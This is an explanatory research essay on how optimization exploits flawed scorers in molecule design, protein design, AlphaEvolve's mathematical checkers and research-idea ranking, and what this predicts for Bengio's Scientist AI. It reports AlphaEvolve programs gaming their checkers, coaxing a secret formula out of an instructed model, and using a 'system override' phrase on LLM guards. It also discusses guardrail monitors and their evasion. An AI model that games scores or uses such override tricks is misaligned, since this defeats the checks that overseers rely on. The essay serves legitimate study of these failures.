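Unlike a benchmark problem, a newly designed molecule or protein has no answer key. Measuring its true value takes a laboratory experiment, so researchers often use a trained model to score thousands of candidates, then make and test only the best few. To find out whether the search exploited the model's errors, they need a check that was not used in the search. In the cases below, that check came from other predictors, laboratory tests, mathematical proof or expert reviewers.

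### Molecules and the three-predictor test

Drug designers look for molecules that act on a particular target, usually a protein involved in a disease. In goal-directed generation, a program proposes molecules, a learned score estimates how likely each one is to be active, and the program changes its proposals to raise the score. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether such a program exploits errors peculiar to one predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

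1. Divide a set of molecules with known activity into two random halves, each with the same proportion of active molecules.
2. Train a predictor on the first half. It is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and its score is the share of trees that vote "active".
3. Train two control predictors, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half.
4. Search for molecules that raise the first predictor's score, and record the scores that the two controls give the same molecules.

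Renz and colleagues ran three search programs on three drug targets. Each search optimized the score from one activity predictor, and two other predictors of about equal accuracy provided control scores. A molecule that is really active should tend to score well with all three. The optimized score rose during the search, but the control scores stayed lower on average and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one predictor or its training data, and recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

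Langevin and colleagues objected that the predictors might disagree just as much about molecules that no search had optimized. To test this, they set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and added close variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates. On these molecules, the gap between the first predictor and the control trained on the other half of the data grew with the first predictor's score, reaching about 0.3 at the highest scores. For one target, EGFR, the highest-scoring molecules got 0.5 to 0.6 from the first predictor and less than 0.2 from the control. The datasets held only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so each predictor learned from a few dozen active examples at most.

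The researchers used the held-out molecules to estimate the range of control scores to expect for each score from the first predictor. The control scores during the search did not fall below this range, so the predictors' existing disagreement could account for the whole gap. But the test is lenient because it compares averages over many molecules with a range that covers 95% of individual scores. Suppose ordinary molecules with a given score have control scores between 0 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3. A search whose molecules averaged 0.15 would pass, although that is half the expected average. For EGFR, the held-out molecules also provide no information about scores above 0.6.

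Even if Langevin and colleagues are right about the cause, the search may still be exploiting errors. When predictors disagree most about the molecules that one of them scores highest, a harder search for high scores will select more overrated molecules, even if none of them is unusual. The source of the errors matters for the remedy. Better data should help if the predictors are weak even on ordinary molecules, but accuracy on ordinary molecules offers little protection if the search leads to strange ones that the predictors misjudge.

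Langevin and colleagues also ran the search on two tasks in which the predictors agreed about held-out molecules. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. In the other, they changed the random forests so that no single molecule could determine a tree's vote. The large gap disappeared in both tasks. But Langevin and colleagues also started the search from held-out molecules similar to the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from random molecules in a large public database. Starting closer to the training data may have kept the search in a region where the predictors agree. Splitting pairs of similar molecules between the halves also makes the control less independent, since both predictors can learn the same mistake.

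Some molecules from these new searches were still poor drug candidates, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Their scores may have been correct, because the predictors estimate activity and not general suitability as a drug. Agreement among predictors is therefore not enough to make a molecule useful. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may still exploit errors.

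Running both kinds of predictor from both starting points would separate the two changes. It would not settle the dispute, because every check so far is another predictor. The decisive control is to test two groups of molecules with the same learned score in the laboratory, one found by the search and one drawn from an ordinary collection. If 40% of each group were active, the search would be adding no errors beyond those that ordinary molecules reveal. If 40% of the ordinary molecules but only 15% of those found by the search were active, the search would be finding errors that ordinary test data miss. Repeating the comparison after longer searches would show whether the difference grows.

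Specialists still treat the problem as unsolved. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists exploiting biases in the scoring function as a risk of goal-directed generation, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists "surrogate misalignment" as a persistent failure of molecular design.

### Proteins that only the predictor liked

Protein designers have made the laboratory comparison that is missing for molecules, although for a different purpose. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, a network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how accurate its prediction is. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this estimate as a score for designing new proteins made of several identical chains joined in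 a symmetric ring.

Their search started from a random sequence and changed it step by step, favouring changes that raised AlphaFold2's confidence and made the predicted assembly more symmetric. It typically settled on a design within a few hundred steps. The researchers chose 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on two confidence measures and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none produced a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. A few designs were marginally soluble, but none of these had both the expected size and the expected internal structure.

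Wicky and colleagues suspected that AlphaFold2 had scored the sequences found by the search too highly. They kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. They used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 to check whether these should still fold into it. The process had much less opportunity to exploit AlphaFold2's errors because AlphaFold2 scored dozens of sequences per design instead of guiding hundreds of successive changes.

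The researchers tested 96 of the redesigned proteins, and the results showed that the search had found good shapes but given them bad sequences. Bacteria produced 71 of the proteins in large amounts, and the median yield rose to 247 milligrams per litre. Fifty had a size consistent with the intended assembly, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The team also determined the atomic structures of seven designs, which differed from the predicted shapes by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the length of a chemical bond.

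A second structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, also separated the two groups. It confidently predicted the shapes of almost all the redesigned sequences but failed to do so for most of the original ones. Renz and colleagues measured this kind of gap between predictors, but here laboratory results agreed with the control predictor.

The results still do not prove that more search made the sequences worse. ProteinMPNN may generate sequences that bacteria produce well. *Improving Protein Expression, Stability, and Function with ProteinMPNN* (Sumida, Núñez-Franco and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can improve these properties, and *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* reports that it rescued failed designs from Rosetta, an older design program, as well as from AlphaFold2. The redesigned group also had to pass a slightly stricter confidence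 threshold. A cleaner test would be to produce sequences from early and late in the same search and check whether the yield falls as confidence rises.

AlphaFold2's confidence was also not designed to measure solubility. The network was trained on proteins with known structures, so its training data included few sequences that fail to fold or dissolve. Part of the failure may therefore come from using an estimate of one quantity to score another, as when a search judges whether a step helps to solve a problem by whether the step is correct.

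### Loopholes in hand-written checkers

A search can also exploit a score that is written by hand rather than learned. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects with useful properties. A language model rewrites computer programs, and a hand-written checker runs each program and scores the object it produces. The best programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several, but sometimes got high scores by exploiting faults in the checker.

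The first problem the researchers tried concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had proved that this quantity cannot exceed 0.411. The checker estimated it by numerical integration, which evaluates a function at a limited number of points and can be badly wrong if the function changes sharply between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every run eventually found a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only bounded step functions with equal steps, for which a computer can calculate the overlap exactly. With that restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the earlier bounds on several related problems.

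Another loophole appeared in a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. Once a graph has a large enough share of the possible edges, it must contain triangles, and Alexander Razborov had already proved the minimum share of triangles for each share of edges. AlphaEvolve had to rediscover this minimum by proposing 100 graphs. The checker plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines.

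The true curve bulges above such lines. The minimum share of triangles is 0 in a graph with half of all possible edges, and about 0.222 in one with two-thirds. Halfway between them, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, so it reported a smaller area than is mathematically possible.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the checker using two proven facts. The minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of edges grows, and it never rises more than three times as fast. In the example, the two graphs together show only that the halfway value is at most 0.222, so the new checker uses that figure. AlphaEvolve can lower the figure only by supplying another real graph. After this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

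Because the repair rests on a proof, no choice of graphs can receive a score better than its true value, apart from rounding errors. The repairs to KataGo's network came with no such guarantee, and new attackers found new versions of the same weakness. Errors are also easier to locate in a hand-written checker, because a programmer can read the code and find the faulty line, while a network's error may depend on thousands of weights.

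The researchers guarded against other loopholes in similar ways:

- **Touching cylinders.** In a search for infinite cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel ones could exploit rounding errors. The checker therefore required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube.
- **A sofa in a corridor.** The task was to find the largest solid that fits around two corners. Standard geometry software accumulated errors, so the researchers wrote a checker that moved the solid in tiny steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside. The best solid has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.
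- **Two speeds of checking.** For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they compared a fast checker that rounds numbers with a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions.

A correct checker can still test too few cases. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that produced the best tiling for all of those grids, but one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes. An unexpected score can also reveal a human mistake. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve ruled out fewer cases than the researchers had expected, and they realized they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

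Two further experiments put language models inside the evaluation. In the first, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could send questions to a cheap language model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but the programs found phrasings that made it repeat the formula. The researchers then limited its replies to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, although the model often gave wrong answers.

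In the second experiment, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle. One always told the truth, one always lied, and the third's honesty depended on the question. The programs could ask two questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The programs then began telling the guards that a system override required them to be truthful, and eventually earned the full $110. The score was accurate, since the programs did find the prize, but they found it by exploiting the models playing the guards instead of solving the puzzle as intended.

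People therefore still have to design a sound checker. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve on three problems, leaves it to mathematicians to ensure that scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Nobody can write an exact checker for a research idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas for new ways of prompting language models by having researchers carry them out. Some ideas came from human experts and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), that system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so the AI ideas had already been selected through a search with an automated judge.

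Si and colleagues took 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas that human experts had rated in an earlier study and assigned them at random to 43 researchers. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper on it. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
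|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on every measure. Stricter reviewing of finished papers may explain why the human ideas' overall rating also fell, but not why the AI ideas' ratings fell further. The AI ideas' final ratings were lower than the human ideas', but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once.

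Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. Once they saw the results, they noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. The researchers carrying out the ideas also made some changes. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made at least one project less convincing. The AI ideas' ratings still fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings when Si and colleagues excluded these six.

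Human experts gave the ratings before the experiments, so the fall in ratings measures how far they overrated the ideas, not the error in the tournament's ranking. The tournament may have contributed if its judge and the experts favored the same features, such as an ambitious plan. But the ratings of AI ideas chosen at random might have fallen just as far. Testing this would require researchers to carry out ideas from different places in the ranking and check whether the ratings of the top-ranked ideas fall furthest.

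The early ratings also predicted the later ratings poorly. Most of the correlations were weak, and the one for the AI ideas' excitement was moderately negative. Choosing the AI ideas first rated most exciting would therefore have tended to select projects later rated less exciting, although 24 ideas are too few to establish a general pattern.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments to predict how well an idea will work. Such a model could filter thousands of ideas without testing each one, or supply the reward for training an idea generator. Because both uses would favour ideas that the model overrates, developers would still need to test some of the selected ideas and compare the results with the predictions.

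## What the cases predict for hypothesis search guided by an internal score

A network that compares several hypotheses about its data before giving an output would need an internal score to rank them. Its search might then favour hypotheses that the score overrates, as other searches have favoured overrated answers. The earlier cases support several predictions about such a network, but it would differ from them in ways that could make the predictions fail.

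### A network trained to approximate the posterior

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

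The system weights each theory by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood (the probability it gives the observed data). The prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory, so a theory that takes ten more bits than a rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight. The system answers a question by taking the weighted average of the theories' answers. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a drug a 30% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the answer is 15%.

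Nobody can compute this average over every possible theory, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate it. One suggested method is the generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to generate each object with probability proportional to a given quantity, here the prior times the likelihood. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the network matches the posterior exactly.

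Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit LawZero develop the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates the posterior probability of a statement given a context. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several sets of them. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much. The paper presents requirements, arguments and proofs but no experiments.

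The Explainer's proposals are a visible search, with the Predictor as the verifier. The Predictor could also search internally, which would be harder to see. Training compares its final probabilities with the posterior, but quantities in its middle layers need not equal the posterior. For example, the Predictor could use a quick measure of simplicity and fit to reduce 1,000 candidate hypotheses to ten, then weigh those ten carefully. Its final probabilities could be good on most questions even if the quick measure were badly wrong about some kinds of hypothesis.

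### Whether trained networks search internally

The best evidence that networks learn to plan comes from games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built like AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and used only the network that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

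The researchers tested whether the network uses information about the third move when it chooses the first, counting each player's turn as one move. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers changed a small detail of a position, ran the network on the altered version, and copied its numbers for one square into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the numbers for the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

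One component of the network also often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Zeroing one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the network's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

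This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would be closer to search. Even a network that represents several lines at once might not rank them by a score. Leela's training was also unusually suited to producing look-ahead, because the data came from games in which an earlier network chose moves with tree search.

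Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can compute the right move and then output a different one. They converted the activity at each layer into move probabilities and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its later layers favoured safe moves, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to weaken its preference for safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

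In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value head gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A researcher who finds an accurate score inside a network therefore cannot assume that it determines the output. To test whether it does, an experiment has to change the score and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found evidence of longer plans in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck permanently. The network, which updates its internal state at every step, represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and influences what it does. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps, and the network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives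 it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how a Sokoban network plans.

All these networks learned to choose moves in games with fixed rules. They are evidence that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, which makes internal search in a posterior-trained network plausible, but they do not show that such a network would list hypotheses and rank them.

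### Why the top hypothesis would be overrated

If the network ranks hypotheses by an imperfect score, the top-ranked hypothesis should be more overrated than the average one, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose the hypotheses' true log posteriors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the score adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives averages for the hypothesis with the highest score.

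| Candidates | Error in its score | Equivalent exaggeration of its probability | True log posterior, compared with the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 10 | +0.69 | 2.0 times | +2.8 |
| 100 | +1.12 | 3.1 times | +4.5 |
| 1,000 | +1.45 | 4.3 times | +5.8 |

As the search considers more hypotheses, the internal score overestimates the chosen one by more, but the chosen hypothesis also gets better. More search would make the choice worse only if the scoring errors were concentrated among the highest scores, as they are for some verifiers of mathematical solutions.

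A score can also include a correction for its own errors. In this example, multiplying every score's distance from the average by 0.8 would remove the exaggeration without changing the ranking. Training on the posterior encourages such a correction because it penalizes overconfident probabilities. But the penalty applies to the final output, not directly to the internal score, and the network can learn the right correction for the very highest scores only if training includes enough of them.

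Tests on ordinary hypotheses would probably miss an error confined to the highest scores. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as a confident estimate that the posterior does not support, such as assigning a statement a probability above 95% when its posterior probability is below 90%. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks toward zero with training, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use. They add that the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training.

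A search could make those rare failures matter, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to include one. The proof limits the share of failures among all the questions put to the Predictor, but gives no specific limit for the hypotheses that a search keeps. However, the problem shrinks if training reduces the failure rate faster than developers enlarge the search.

### Where the gap should be widest

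The gap between a hypothesis's score and its posterior probability should be wider when good hypotheses are rare, just as a verifier's approvals are least reliable on hard problems.

The probabilities of hypotheses must also sum to 100%, which creates a problem that does not arise with move and answer scores. Suppose the search misses a theory with 90% of the posterior but finds all the others. If the system divides the full 100% among the theories it found, each looks ten times as probable as it should. A theory with a true posterior of 6% then gets 60%, even if the system calculated its prior and likelihood perfectly.

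*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats missed theories as an unavoidable difficulty, and compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. The system would then not overlook a known theory, but it could still fail to find a better one.

The gap may also widen on unfamiliar data, though the evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues' value model had a larger deficit on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but the deficit of their process reward model hardly changed. Segan and colleagues' value network was not measurably less accurate on rare teams. A network trained on the posterior should also become less certain when it has little relevant data, which ordinary value networks do not reliably do.

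### Second opinions, longer searches and repairs

Similarly trained networks are likely to overrate some of the same hypotheses. The four networks that Segan and colleagues trained on the same flawed statistics, for example, rarely disagreed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using one instance of Scientist AI to check another. The checker would answer a different question, whether releasing an answer could cause harm, but a copy with the same weights might rely on the same overrated theory.

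A checker with different training can avoid some of the errors that search exploits. A second structure predictor rejected most of the protein sequences that AlphaFold2 had wrongly favoured. The ring-building adversary, without retraining, won only a few percent of its games against other Go programs. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

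Extra search should correct an error when it reaches a result the system can evaluate reliably. A Go program can sometimes search far enough ahead to find the capture that its value head failed to predict. For a mathematical conjecture, the equivalent is a complete proof that a computer can check. Many hypotheses have no such endpoint. Bengio and colleagues give people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as examples of things nobody can observe directly, so the system can only estimate their probability. On questions like these, a longer search compares more estimates but never reaches a known answer.

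Repairing one overrated hypothesis may also leave similar ones overrated, as KataGo's training on known ring positions left it vulnerable to new kinds of ring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests closing loopholes during use by generating explanations and artificial examples around a suspicious question and then revising the estimate. How well this works would depend on whether the examples cover the whole class of errors. The Go experiments give reason for pessimism, because finding most of the new variants took long training runs.

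### No opponent inside the network

KataGo's worst failures came from opponents trained to beat it. A posterior-trained network need not contain such an adversary, so the Go attacks don't show how often the network's own search would find severe errors.

Bengio and colleagues try to rule out a hidden opponent by requiring that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. They also consider the objection that a goal-directed process might arise inside the network anyway. Their reply is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much even with the guardrail in place:

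P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

When possible Predictors are grouped by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. Training can multiply the share within a group by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Neither number can be calculated in practice, so the argument depends on reasons for thinking both are small.

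The main argument is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one example, harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

A blind spot would make the errors dependent even if the Predictor had no hidden goal. If the Predictor underestimates the danger of a certain style of conversation, that single fault could cause most of the 10,000 errors. KataGo misjudged rings in thousands of games because of what appears to be one weakness. A fault that affects only rare cases would also add little to the average training loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect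 the loss.

The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper leaves adversarial questions for future work. Its theorem is not meant to prevent honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a search that favours overrated hypotheses by accident.

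If the guardrail screens plans from another AI system, that system could still act as an opponent by repeatedly proposing plans until one passes.

### Errors that training can correct

KataGo had little chance to correct its mistake about rings of stones through self-play, but a GFlowNet can learn from any hypothesis it generates, as long as it can calculate the prior and the likelihood. Developers can also focus training on hypotheses where the network's current estimates are poor, much as Lightman and colleagues collected the wrong solutions that their verifier scored highest.

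Training a network on the hypotheses it generates could reverse the usual pattern, in which search exploits overrated candidates. A network that generates hypotheses in proportion to their scores produces overrated ones often, so training has many chances to lower their scores. It rarely produces underrated ones, so those errors last longer. After extensive training, the main problem might be good hypotheses that the network never produces. The hypotheses it does produce would then look too probable because the missing ones' probability would be divided among them, even though training had corrected their scores relative to one another.

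The correction also depends on how accurate the likelihood is. For large theories, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects the inference machine itself to estimate how well a theory fits the data. The network would tend to underestimate the likelihood of a theory whose consequences are hard to work out, because it would miss the few outcomes that the theory makes probable.

According to the proposal, this has a practical benefit, since chemists can predict more about large molecules from approximate chemical theories than from the full equations of quantum physics. But it would also be a systematic error affecting a whole class of theories, and more training toward the same faulty target would reproduce it.

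The proposal anticipates a version of the problem. It warns that a system that optimizes its plans against an overconfident model of the world can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. It suggests considering every plausible theory, so that a plan looks good only if it does well on average across them. This protects against uncertainty that the network represents correctly, but not against a confident error in its estimate of the posterior.

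### Sampling instead of maximizing

Scientist AI would draw theories at random in proportion to their estimated probability, while best-of-*n* always takes the theory with the highest score. Suppose the best of 797 theories has a true posterior of 20%, a poor one has 0.5%, and the other 795 have 0.1% each. If the network overrates the poor theory by a factor of 50, that theory's score is equivalent to 25%. Best-of-*n* would always choose the poor theory if it found it, while a sampler would choose it about 20% of the time. Drawing more samples and averaging over them would not increase that share.

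Sampling therefore limits the damage, although 20% is still 40 times too much. The protection also depends on the sampler's temperature, *T*. The sampler raises each score to the power 1/*T*, so a lower temperature favours high scores more strongly.

| Temperature | Share of samples: best theory | Share of samples: overrated theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

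*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that changing the temperature is one way to turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, and warns that sampling high-probability plans might resemble reward maximization. A developer who drew 1,000 theories at a temperature of 1 and kept only the highest-scoring one would be doing best-of-*n* again.

The quantity that guides the sampler could also lead it to favour false explanations. For difficult questions, the proposal is to generate short explanations that reduce uncertainty about an answer. Suppose a sound explanation raises an answer's probability from 60% to 80%, while one containing a false statement that the network overrates raises it to 99%. The sampler would favour the second explanation because it reduces uncertainty more. The system is also supposed to check that an explanation's statements are jointly probable, but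 the same network would estimate that probability, so the check could miss the error.

An internal search might keep a few high-scoring hypotheses instead of sampling. Training a network to output accurate probabilities does not determine how it selects hypotheses while computing those probabilities, and keeping only the high-scoring ones may give accurate answers on most questions with little compute.

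### A test with an exact answer

Researchers could test these predictions on problems small enough to solve exactly. One suitable task is to infer which of five variables directly cause which others. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs without loops, and with a suitable statistical model a computer can calculate the exact posterior probability of each one. Existing GFlowNets can already generate causal models for small problems like this. The experiment could run as follows:

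1. Train a network to estimate the log posterior of any graph, given a dataset. Leave some kinds of dataset out of training.
2. Freeze the network. For each new dataset, draw 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 graphs at random and keep the one with the highest learned score.
3. Subtract the exact log posterior of the selected graph from its learned score. Compare this gap with the average gap for randomly drawn graphs.
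4. Record whether the exact posterior of the selected graph rises or falls as the number of candidates grows.
5. Repeat the selection with exact scores in place of learned ones, and with sampling at several temperatures.

Each pattern of results would have a different meaning:

| Gap for the selected graph, with more candidates | Exact posterior of the selected graph | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
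| Stays near zero | Rises | The score is reliable even at the top |
| Grows | Rises | The search exaggerates its choice but still helps |
| Grows | Falls | Overoptimization |

Researchers could test whether the gap is wider on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. Training several networks with different random seeds, and others on different data, would show how often the networks overrate the same graphs. Researchers could also add the selected graphs to the training data, retrain, and search again to see whether the gap disappears or moves to similar graphs.

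To test whether a search that builds on its own results finds worse errors than random draws do, the researchers could start from a random graph and repeatedly add, remove or reverse a link, keeping changes that raise the score. They would then compare the resulting graphs with randomly drawn graphs that have the same score. A larger gap for the graphs found by the search would mean that the search leads to kinds of graph that the network scores less accurately than usual.

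Testing an internal score would be harder. The researchers would train a network to take in a dataset and output the probability of each causal link, but not to score whole graphs. They would then look for internal activity that tracks how strongly the network favours particular graphs. If that activity guides the output, raising it for one graph should raise the probabilities the network gives to that graph's links.

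An internal score might also use its own scale, so a high score would not by itself mean that the graph is overrated. The researchers would first use randomly chosen graphs to find which exact posterior usually goes with each score. They could then check whether the graphs the network favours have lower posteriors than their scores suggest.

The researchers could vary the amount of internal search by using a network that updates its state repeatedly, like the Sokoban player, and letting it run for more steps before it answers. They would need to confirm that the network uses the extra steps to consider more graphs, since it might use them for something else.

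A negative result on five variables would not rule out the problem in a much larger system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that researchers have tried these training methods only on short theories in specific domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. For theories written in ordinary language, nobody can calculate the exact posterior, so researchers would have to estimate the gap from proofs, new experiments or predictions that later events confirm or refute.
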